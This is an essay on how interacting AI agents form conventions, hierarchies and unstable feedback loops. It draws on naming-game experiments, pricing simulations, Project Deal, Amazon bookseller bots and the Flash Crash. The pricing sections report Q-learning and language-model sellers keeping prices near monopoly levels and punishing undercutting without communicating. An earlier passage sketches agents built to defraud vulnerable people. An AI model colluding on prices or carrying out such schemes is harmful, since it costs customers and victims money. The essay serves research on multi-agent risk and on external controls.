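Brey's own view, *differentiated constructivism*, is that an artefact's effects come partly from its material design and partly from how people represent it, and that an observer can usually tell these apart. His example is the bench on which servants and tradesmen waited in the hallways of wealthy Victorian houses. Its hardness and sparse carving were physical facts, but it marked the people sitting on it as inferior because Victorians associated plain furniture with the lower classes. Brey thinks the two approaches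 can work together. The symmetrical vocabulary shows what a porter and a door-closer have in common, and the ordinary one explains how each does the job.

The distinction between force and symbols matters more for AI agents than for benches and bridges, which don't respond to language. An AI agent runs on physical machines, but much of its input and output is language. A person who wants to change what it does can therefore cut off its access or write to it.

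### A sociology and a criminology of machines

Campedelli uses actor-network theory to argue that criminologists should stop treating AI only as a tool that people use. He draws on symmetry, translation, and *mediation*, the idea that things alter the intentions of those who act through them. This approach has some precedent in criminology. In 2015, van der Wagen and Pieters studied botnets, which are networks of infected computers that somebody controls, as combinations of human and machine actors.

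He distinguishes two ways systems of AI agents could do wrong. In the first, someone builds them to commit a crime. One agent might look for vulnerable people on social media, another win their trust, a third extract their bank details and a fourth move the money. In the second, which he calls unplanned emergent deviance, misconduct arises from interactions among agents that nobody designed to do harm and that may each be acceptable on their own.

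Campedelli has to supply his own standard of wrongdoing because actor-network theory has none. He calls behaviour *deviant* if it departs from technical, social or normative expectations, *unlawful* if it breaks a codified rule, and *criminal* if it falls under criminal law. Agents that distort marketplace prices without breaking any law would count only as deviant.

Symmetry helps with unplanned deviance, where looking for a guilty mind would mislead an investigator. It is much less useful for the bank fraud, where an investigator most needs to know that a person wanted the money and the agents were carrying out that person's plan. Campedelli recognises this when he says that responsibility in such cases traces more directly to humans, but the idea comes from ordinary criminology, not from Latour.

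Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues propose a *sociology of machines*, reviving a call Woolgar made in 1985. They say earlier work in this line, including actor-network theory, stayed largely conceptual, and they want experiments, interaction logs and causal analysis instead. They expect human sociology to provide a starting point but doubt it will fully explain how groups of AI agents behave.

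They also give a formal definition of agents that learn from one another. Suppose there are $n$ agents. At each step, agent $i$ has an internal state $h_i$, observes its surroundings $e_i$ and receives social information $d_i$ from the others, which includes messages and actions it has witnessed. Its next state is

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\left(e_i^{(t+1)},\, d_i^{(t+1)}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the agent's own way of turning input into a state. The social information comes from everyone's previous states, through an exchange function $\phi_t$:

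$$\left(d_1^{(t+1)}, \dots, d_n^{(t+1)}\right) = \phi_t\left(h_1^{(t)}, \dots, h_n^{(t)}\right)$$

So each agent's state affects what the others receive, and their states affect what it receives next. Someone who tested agent 1 alone would learn about $f_1$ but not about the inputs it will get once the others respond to it. The equations show where to look for change, but they don't predict anything until someone fills in $f_i$ and $\phi_t$, which nobody can write down in a useful form for language models.

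In older research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents updated their own parameters as they interacted, so $f_i$ kept changing. Current language-model agents mostly adapt *in context*, which means that the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during the interaction, and behaviour changes because the text given to the model changes. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that a behaviour that emerges in one context may disappear when the agent moves to another, unless the contextual data moves with it.

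### A door-closer and a purchasing agent

These accounts suggest an argument against relying on AI agents for stability. It is a reconstruction, since none of these authors states it in full:

1. Networks last because people delegate tasks to things that change more slowly than the people they bind.
2. AI agents reinterpret their tasks, respond to other agents, and give way to new versions on a vendor's schedule.
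3. So delegating a task to an AI agent does not make a network durable in the same way.

The first premise generalises from Latour. In Brey's summary, Latour calls delegation an *inscription* when it produces a more durable association, and people often choose machines for this because machines often create more durable associations than humans do. The second premise combines what Ferrarotti and colleagues write about adaptation with the fact that companies selling access to AI models regularly retire old ones.

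Suppose guests at a hotel keep leaving the front door open. The manager could hire a porter to close it, but the porter would have to turn up every day and pay attention. A hydraulic door-closer does the job with less supervision, although, as Latour observed, guests have to push harder and small children may struggle.

The hotel manager instructs an AI agent to keep 400 clean towels in stock at the lowest total cost. In March a supplier's sales agent offers 12 percent off in return for a two-year contract. The purchasing agent accepts because the total cost falls. The manager had never considered that the agent might choose the length of a contract. In June the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model. The new version counts late deliveries as a cost and starts placing extra orders with a more expensive but more punctual supplier, so the hotel now pays both suppliers. Nobody has changed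 the instruction, and both readings of "lowest total cost" are defensible.

| | Door-closer | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Someone opening the door | Stock levels, prices and messages from suppliers' agents |
| How someone can defeat it | Wedge the door or unscrew the arm | Cut off its access, or send it a tempting offer |
| What a failure looks like | The door stands open or slams | Towels keep arriving, on worse terms |
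| Who changes it | The hotel, when it wears out | The hotel, by editing the instruction, or the vendor, by replacing the model |
| What it relies on | Screws, oil and guests who can push | The vendor, the payment system and staff who read the orders |

In the notation of Ferrarotti and colleagues, the door-closer has an $e$ but no $d$, because it responds to the door but takes in nothing from other door-closers or from anyone's arguments. The purchasing agent is useful because it can take in offers and respond to them, which is also how the two-year contract came about. This adaptability makes the purchasing agent more of an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria, but also a worse substitute for a door-closer.

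### Repair, frozen models and contracts

The first premise overstates how dependable artefacts are. Latour's essay on the door-closer, first published in 1988 under the name Jim Johnson, starts with one that has broken down and a notice asking people to shut the door themselves. *Inventing the Social* (2020) includes photographs that Andrés Jaque took in 2012 in the basement of the Barcelona Pavilion, a landmark of modern architecture. They show a faded velvet curtain, hoses, a vacuum cleaner, a mop, a filtering system, old plexiglass cladding and a broken door. The building upstairs can look permanent because people keep cleaning it and replacing its parts.

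Durability doesn't always need a device either. Everyday knowledge of how to use a car can outlast any particular car. Brey mentions that the instructions in a car's manual become more reliable once they are part of this knowledge than when drivers have to look them up.

So the first premise is false as stated, but a weaker version holds. A thing helps to sustain a network if it changes slowly enough, and fails visibly enough, for the people who maintain it to keep up. The door-closer meets this condition because, when it fails, anyone in the lobby can see that the door is open. The purchasing agent may not, because its orders look normal, the cupboard is full, and the hotel might not notice the second supplier until somebody checks the accounts. The lack of visible failure seems a more serious problem than the speed of change, since the hotel cannot repair a fault that nobody has noticed.

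The second premise is weak for a different reason, because a model can be steadier than the premise implies. A saved copy of a model doesn't get tired, resign or hold a grudge against a supplier. If the hotel would otherwise hire a new purchasing clerk every summer, the same model with the same instruction and a fresh context may well give more uniform results. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can also keep it for as long as it likes, so the vendor's schedule affects only deployers that rent.

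But a fixed model guarantees only a fixed $f$, not fixed behaviour. Suppose a purchasing agent may pay up to 5 percent more than the last price anyone paid, and sellers' agents always ask for the maximum. The rule never changes, yet after ten purchases a £100 order costs about £163. A real agent would probably have better instructions, but the example shows why freezing the model is not enough when its inputs come from others who respond to it. Freezing also preserves whatever flaws the model has.

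Replacement may become more disruptive if successive models grow less like people. Campedelli illustrates formally how this could happen. Developers increasingly train models on text produced by other models, and without enough human text, each generation's behaviour can move further from human behaviour. A manager who replaces one clerk with another can rely on a rough sense of how people read instructions, but that sense would be a worse guide to a model several generations later. Developers can select and mix their training data, however, so the illustration shows that drift is possible but not how large it will be.

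Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would hold only for the agent itself. The most durable thing in the towel story is the two-year contract, which outlasts the model that agreed to it. Contracts, message formats and payment systems may provide the durability while agents are replaced, just as a firm's purchasing department outlasts its clerks. On this view, the hotel should keep the stable parts of the task outside the model. Its payment system could refuse any order above £2,000 and any supplier not on a list, and require a manager's signature on any contract longer than a month.

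Brey's discussion of strong and weak prescriptions helps show which of these measures will hold. A warning light that flashes when the driver has no seat belt on is a weak prescription, because the driver can ignore it. An interlock that keeps the car from starting until the driver fastens the belt is a strong one, though someone who knows the wiring can still get around it. A sentence in an agent's instructions is more like the warning light, while a limit in the payment system is more like the interlock, as long as the agent cannot change the payment settings.

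Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of the conclusion, because the network's durability then comes from fixed limits outside the agent. Those limits also cover only the cases somebody foresaw. The signature rule would have stopped the two-year contract, but neither that rule nor the £2,000 limit would have stopped small extra orders from a second approved supplier. The hotel could add a rule for that case, and for the next one, but each rule would take away some of the discretion that made it want an agent rather than a standing order for towels.

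## Stable outcomes that no participant chose

The hotel can set limits for its own purchasing agent but not for its suppliers' agents. As these agents deal with each other every day, they form going rates and habits that nobody sets. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that nobody authorised the terms that come to prevail, even though somebody authorised each bargain.

In recent experiments, AI agents have agreed on names, set prices and haggled over a broken bicycle. The agents often settle into lasting patterns without a controller, and some of these patterns leave people worse off.

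### The naming game

A *convention* is an arbitrary pattern that people follow because others follow it, such as greeting with a handshake. The naming game is a standard test of whether conventions can form without anyone imposing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. Each interaction had four steps:

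1. The simulation picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent chose a name from a list of ten letters, without seeing the other's choice. The simulation shuffled the list every time.
3. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
4. Each agent's memory kept its last five interactions, including both choices and the points, and the agent saw this record the next time it played.

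Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points. They didn't mention a larger group, and nothing rewarded group-wide agreement. Memories start empty, so early matches are mostly luck. But an agent that matches on a name tends to use it again, and one that fails to match tends to copy its partner. Each match therefore makes a name more common in other agents' memories, until one name dominates.

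This happened with all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, which were three generations of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model except the oldest Llama, the agents settled on a shared name within 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups that chose from 26 letters. Once a group had converged, its agents kept using the same name indefinitely.

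Those models are now old. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) covers twelve models and gives a more mixed picture. Two formed no convention. Six reached one within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Records of early play exist for five of those six, and in each case all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Only one in ten would have matched by chance. These agents can't have developed the convention by interacting, because they agreed before they had any experience of each other. Their order came from shared training, which also works without a controller but is a different process from mutual adjustment.

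### A preference that single agents did not show

In the experiments of Ashery and colleagues, some letters became the convention much more often than others. If agents have no favourites, each letter should win about equally often. The agents' own preferences explain part of the difference. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A on their first move, and A became the convention. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the oldest Llama had no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

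To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and looked closely at Llama 3.1. An agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, and on the second move the figure was 48.7 percent. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from a coin toss. On the third move the figure was 56.3 percent, which chance could not plausibly explain.

The difference came from how agents responded to particular histories. When an agent played Q and met an M, then switched to M and met a Q, it went back to Q 45 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to M 85 percent of the time. An agent with no bias toward either letter would have gone back equally often in both cases.

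A bias of six percentage points is small, but its effect compounds because each agent's partners share the bias and every match reinforces the favoured name. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) includes a simple model of such a bias, in which an agent that knows both names picks one of them with a fixed probability other than one half. In a similar model, Ashery and colleagues found that a bias quickly led the whole population to adopt the favoured name.

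Baronchelli concludes that someone could inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group. That is true if the inspector only gives a fresh agent the list and sees what it picks, but the researchers found the bias by testing a single agent with prepared memories. In the notation of Ferrarotti and colleagues, the bias was always in $f_i$ but showed only for certain values of the social information $d_i$. In practice, it is hard to know which histories to try. A tester can check all 16 possible histories when there are two letters and two past interactions, but with ten letters and five past interactions there are ten billion.

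Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in these experiments. They described the game to fourteen models and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, but they were worse at predicting where the whole group would end up. The agents may therefore have been reproducing textbook results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code removes an agent's other names after a match, which would make convergence trivial.

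The objection about the code doesn't fit the two-letter results well. Agents that had just matched on Q still chose M 0.3 percent of the time, so M was evidently still available. The objection about training data is stronger, but it matters more to a sociologist than to someone who governs agents, because the agents that companies deploy will have been trained on the same textbooks. It also leaves the bias unexplained, since the theory of coordination games gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes the related point that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary from model to model.

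*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether such an agreement reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or chance, which any observer should probably ask. Answering this requires watching more than one group. If many groups start from scratch and reach different names, chance decided the outcome, but if they keep reaching the same name, the cause is something that the agents share.

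### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with groups that had already settled on Q or M, then added a *committed minority* of agents that always used the other letter. If the minority was above a certain size, all the other agents switched to its letter; otherwise the group stayed mixed.

In comparable experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to change a group's convention. Among the AI agents, the required share ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2 percent case was a single committed agent in a group of 48. Llama 3.1 groups that started with their less favored letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

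The 2026 benchmark supports the same conclusion. It reports how large a minority must be to overturn a convention in seven models, and none of the thresholds falls within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. The threshold is 20 percent for two models and 30 percent or more for the other five. In two further models, no minority tested overturned the convention.

The share of a human group needed to change a convention is a poor guide to groups of AI agents. If one agent can change a convention, an attacker needs to control only one agent. If it takes two-thirds of the group, a platform that wants to correct a harmful convention may have to replace most of the agents, which comes close to central control.

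These experiments differ greatly from commerce, since the agents were identical, met at random and had only points at stake. Ashery and colleagues say future work should use realistic social networks, mix different models and try conventions with more meaning than letters of the alphabet.

### Why a stable outcome can be a bad one

An outcome is stable if participants have no reason to leave it on their own, or if they drift back to it after a disturbance. It is good if it serves the people it affects, by whatever standard one thinks is right. In the naming game, the stable outcomes and the good ones are nearly the same, because every letter works as well as any other and all the agents gain from agreeing.

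A small change to the points separates them. Suppose that matching on Q earns 100 points, matching on M earns only 60, and a mismatch still costs 50. The group has settled on M. An agent that switches to Q by itself loses 50 points at each meeting instead of gaining 60. If a share $x$ of its partners use Q, then switching pays only when

$$100x - 50(1-x) > 60(1-x) - 50x$$

which means that $x$ has to exceed 42 percent. Until then each agent does best by sticking with M, although every one of them would be better off if they all used Q. (This is arithmetic, not a finding. Ashery and colleagues didn't test unequal rewards.) The widely disliked standard that nobody can abandon alone has the same structure.

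In that example, the participants themselves lose. An order can also suit its participants well while harming people outside it. Researchers have studied this most in pricing.

### Pricing by trial and error

A seller that cuts its price wins customers at first, but its rivals may retaliate. Economists compare the resulting prices with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, no seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price while the others keep theirs. The *monopoly price* is what one owner of all the sellers would charge.

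Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market and let them find their own prices. The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation. It had 15 prices to choose from, and the situation was just the two prices from the period before, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the program updated one entry:

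$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The program chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted towards choosing the price with the highest estimated value. Nobody told it to cooperate, and it could not communicate with its rival.

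Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means that the sellers do as well as a monopolist. In this market the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, against a cost of 1. If one scales the market so that competition earns each seller 22.29 and monopoly earns it 33.75, then a seller earning 32 has a profit gain of (32 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 85 percent. That is what the programs achieved in the main case. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent.

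High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers tested how the programs responded to a price cut. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price. From a settled price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then rose back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs' calculations, so that later punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16 percent.

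These programs enforced their rules at the customers' expense, and they did so without the government that Hayek thought an order usually needs for enforcement.

Inspecting one program wouldn't have helped much, even though its table can be read in full. The table contains no strategy until the programs interact, and after that each program's responses make sense only alongside those of the rival it learned with. The researchers found no recognisable pattern when they averaged strategies across sessions, and they suggest studying the programs in pairs.

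The set-up differs from a real market most obviously in its pace. At mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years, although prices started to rise much earlier than that. The effect weakened with more sellers, but the gain was still 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The gain fell below 60 percent when a competitor entered and left at random.

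Later researchers disputed what the high prices meant. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises studies that trace the prices to programs that explored too little, or to details of the learning rule. It also cites evidence from outside the laboratory: in German towns where two petrol stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This supports the idea that the effect comes from interaction, but it can't show what the software was doing.

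### Language models as price-setters

Language models don't need 850,000 periods of practice, because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two agents based on GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw its costs, the notes it had written to itself the period before, and up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales. It was told to maximise long-run profit, but was told nothing about cooperating with the competitor or retaliating against it.

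The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One added that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level. Sellers given the profitability wording earned nearly as much as a monopolist, while those given the undercutting wording each earned 28.6 on average, a profit gain of about 55 percent.

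The reminder about undercutting changed the agents' emphasis without giving them new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price would sell more, agents with either set of instructions said yes in 20 out of 20 trials. The effects of changing the instructions were also hard to predict. Telling agents that early profit is better than late profit ought to make a rational seller compete harder, but when the researchers tried it, average profit barely moved and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

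Reasoning about avoiding price wars was part of the cause. When the researchers rewound the finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue, that agent set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, so this can hardly be the whole explanation, and Fish and colleagues call it only a contributing factor.

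A careful deployer would probably have approved these agents. With no competitor, GPT-4 found a near-optimal price within 100 periods in all three runs, so a test of a single agent would have shown a competent price-setter. A lawyer reading the instructions would have found nothing about collusion. Competition law also generally requires an agreement, and these sellers never made one.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the wording about profitability. The average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of about 43 percent, and the median was 29.19, a gain of about 60 percent. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, though on average its prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

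### Markets with different agents

Two sellers with the same model and the same instructions are about the easiest case for coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, and a "short-sighted" one to focus on immediate profit.

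| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

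These are price increases, so they aren't comparable with the profit gains above. Having four or more sellers made it harder to keep prices high, as did differences in patience, information or algorithm type. Differences in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Lee found less reason to hope that the ordinary variety of models in a market would solve the problem. He put four sellers in a market and gave them inexpensive models from four providers, testing every combination in which all four sellers used the same model, two used one and two used another, or each used a different one. When all four used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the possible profit gain, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, which hurt sellers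 as well as customers.

The Claude and Gemini results are striking because the sellers had a strong incentive to undercut each other. If one seller had cut its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged, its profit would have risen from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's would have fallen to 0.08.

Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The outcome depended on which models were present. Gemini opened at the highest price and pulled the others' prices up, whereas two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling. Although Gemini raised prices, DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini held prices up while its rivals charged a few cents less, and it responded to a new undercut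 only about one time in five.

Lee's findings and those of Keppo and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies varied different things. A seller's patience and information affect whether it gains from cooperating and whether it can detect a rival's price cut, but the company that trained its model need not affect either. Still, four patient DeepSeek agents raised prices by only 11 percent while four Claude agents came close to monopoly profits, so the number of sellers alone is not a reliable safeguard.

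Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to its market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In a one-off contest, such sellers should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that read the full history of everyone's prices and posted a new price each period kept prices high. Other agents read a summary of their own past profits and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. When these agents faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who looks only at the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines the price.

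By late 2026, several teams had found that language-model sellers can reach high prices and keep them there without communicating. Whether they do depends on the model, the number of sellers, what they can see and how their deployers have set them up, and nobody can reliably predict the result from these factors. Sellers can also divide a market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests enforced market rules, builds on an experiment in which language-model firms did this by splitting up the products.

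The main thing missing is evidence from real markets. Some airlines have begun to use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say the practice is too recent for large-scale public data to exist. The simulated customers follow a fixed formula, and the simulations rarely include a new competitor that could take advantage of the high prices.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had simpler stakes but involved real people and real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then spent a week posting offers and negotiating on Slack, and no human could step in. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

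Anthropic ran three other versions at the same time. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants could see one version of each kind on Slack, but Anthropic didn't tell them until the end which version counted or how the versions differed.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so a person with Haiku couldn't make up the difference with tougher instructions.

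The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. They could already compare the two versions on Slack, and for the survey Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs, without saying which model had represented them. This counts against Baronchelli's explanation that they had no way of seeing the deal they might have got. Of the 28 people who had used Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. That split could easily be chance, and the survey is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

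A week is also too short to establish a stable pattern, but Project Deal does provide a plausible reason why an unequal one might last. In the pricing experiments, retaliation deterred sellers from leaving the arrangement. A person who gets $38 for a bike and thinks the deal was fair has no reason to leave, even without the threat of retaliation.

Inspecting single agents would have worked much better here than in the naming game or the pricing experiments. Running Opus and Haiku through the same negotiations would quickly reveal the gap between them. Anthropic could do this because it controlled all the agents and could repeat the whole market four times. A customer in an ordinary market sells the bike once and has no other result to compare with the sale.

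## How interacting agents become unstable or form hierarchies

The pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues settled on high prices and returned to them after a disturbance, but some programs never settle. In April 2011, for example, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking over a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, while used copies started at $35.54.

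### The booksellers' arithmetic

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how he worked out the sellers' rules after a colleague in his laboratory tried to buy a copy. About once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If $b_t$ is bordeebook's price after round $t$, then

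$$b_{t+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times b_t \approx 1.268\, b_t$$

So the price grew by about 27 percent a round and doubled in just under three rounds. This fits the prices Eisen recorded. Eight rounds multiply a price by about 6.7, which takes bordeebook's price from an early $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. If the climb began at an ordinary price of about $135, it took 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks at one round a day. On 19 April, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97. This was again 1.2706 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's program was apparently still following the same rule.

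For any two multipliers $a$ and $c$, the price after $t$ rounds is $(ac)^t$ times the starting price. It grows without limit if $ac$ is above 1, so stability requires $ac \le 1$.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a sensible price. If both sellers had used profnath's multiplier, the product would have been 0.9966 and their prices would have halved about every 204 rounds. Prices settle at a reasonable level only if at least one seller takes account of something other than its competitor's price. If bordeebook had averaged its usual marked-up price with a fixed $100, the price would have settled at about $137 from any starting point. A cap in only one of the programs would also have worked. If profnath's price had been capped at $500, bordeebook's would have stopped at $635.

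Neither pricing rule is faulty on its own. Against a competitor who always charges $100, profnath charges $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. Undercutting slightly is an ordinary way to win customers. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy if someone ordered it. He faults both programs for lacking a sanity check, but that omission is harmless until each seller's price depends on the other's. Prices then grow by a factor of 1.268 each round, which is the product of the two sellers' multipliers and isn't written in either program.

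### Perrow and the reliable organisations

The booksellers' spiral did little damage, partly because each round took a day and no one had to buy the book. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied systems with much less slack. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it identifies two properties that make a system dangerous in combination:

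- **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect each other outside the planned sequence, often in ways that operators don't expect or can't see.
- **Tight coupling** means that a change in one part reaches others so fast that there is no time to step in. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow's description of it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items".

In what Perrow calls a *system accident*, several small failures combine in a way the designers did not anticipate. Each failure may be trivial and have its own backup. He calls such accidents "normal" in systems with both properties, meaning that they are built into the system and will happen eventually, even if rarely. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

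Perrow also thought that these systems need contradictory kinds of control. Tightly coupled systems need central authority and strict obedience to procedure, because there is no time to improvise. Complex systems need decentralized authority, because the people on the spot must be free to respond to problems that no procedure covers, and a central authority could not keep up with all the decisions. If he is right, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled is unsafe with or without central control.

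Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which ought to fail often on Perrow's account but seldom do. Their best-known case is the flight deck of a US Navy aircraft carrier. The crew has a formal hierarchy and strict rules, but informal networks take over much of the work when events are uncertain and fast-moving. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt landings. La Porte and Consolini's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) attributes this reliability to culture, design, training and authority that moves to whoever is best placed to decide. On this view, an organisation can meet Perrow's contradictory demands by switching between ways of working as conditions change.

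The dispute is hard to settle with evidence, because a carrier that has run for years without a disaster may be reliable or may not have had its accident yet. Perrow accepted that people can change the underlying properties, and thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. According to *High reliability organizations*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson analyses the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them.

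Both ideas also apply more narrowly than people often assume. Bourrier (2011) points out that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, and that the original high-reliability organisations were strictly required never to fail. An aircraft carrier's crew trains together under one command, which can lend its authority to a junior sailor and take it back. An insurer could perhaps arrange its own agents and staff in a similar way. But agents whose deployers have never heard of each other have no common training or command, so the research gives little reason to expect high reliability from them.

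### The Flash Crash of 2010

Financial markets relied on fast, interacting programs from many firms well before language models. On 6 May 2010 one of these markets collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the official report by the staff of two US regulators.

Investors were already nervous that day about European debt. By 2:30 in the afternoon, orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 a large investor began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor, using methods that took account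 of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

The official account of the fall runs as follows:

1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so by 2:41 they were selling again.
2. Their trading increased the volume, and the investor's program responded by selling faster.
3. Other buyers were scarce, so the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 but ended up with only about 200 more than they had at the start.
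4. Orders to buy fell below 1 percent of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

The exchange's own software then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the second step as a feedback loop, in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume sped up the selling. The booksellers' condition shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading over the next minute, including resales. The program responds by selling $0.09m$ more, so the loop keeps growing only if $m$ exceeds about 11. If every contract went straight to an investor who wanted to keep it, $m$ would be 1 and the loop would die out. Rapid reselling can push $m$ much higher. This calculation leaves out the falling price, which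 gave other people reasons to sell as well. The program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but according to the official report, volume is an unreliable measure of this when prices are volatile.

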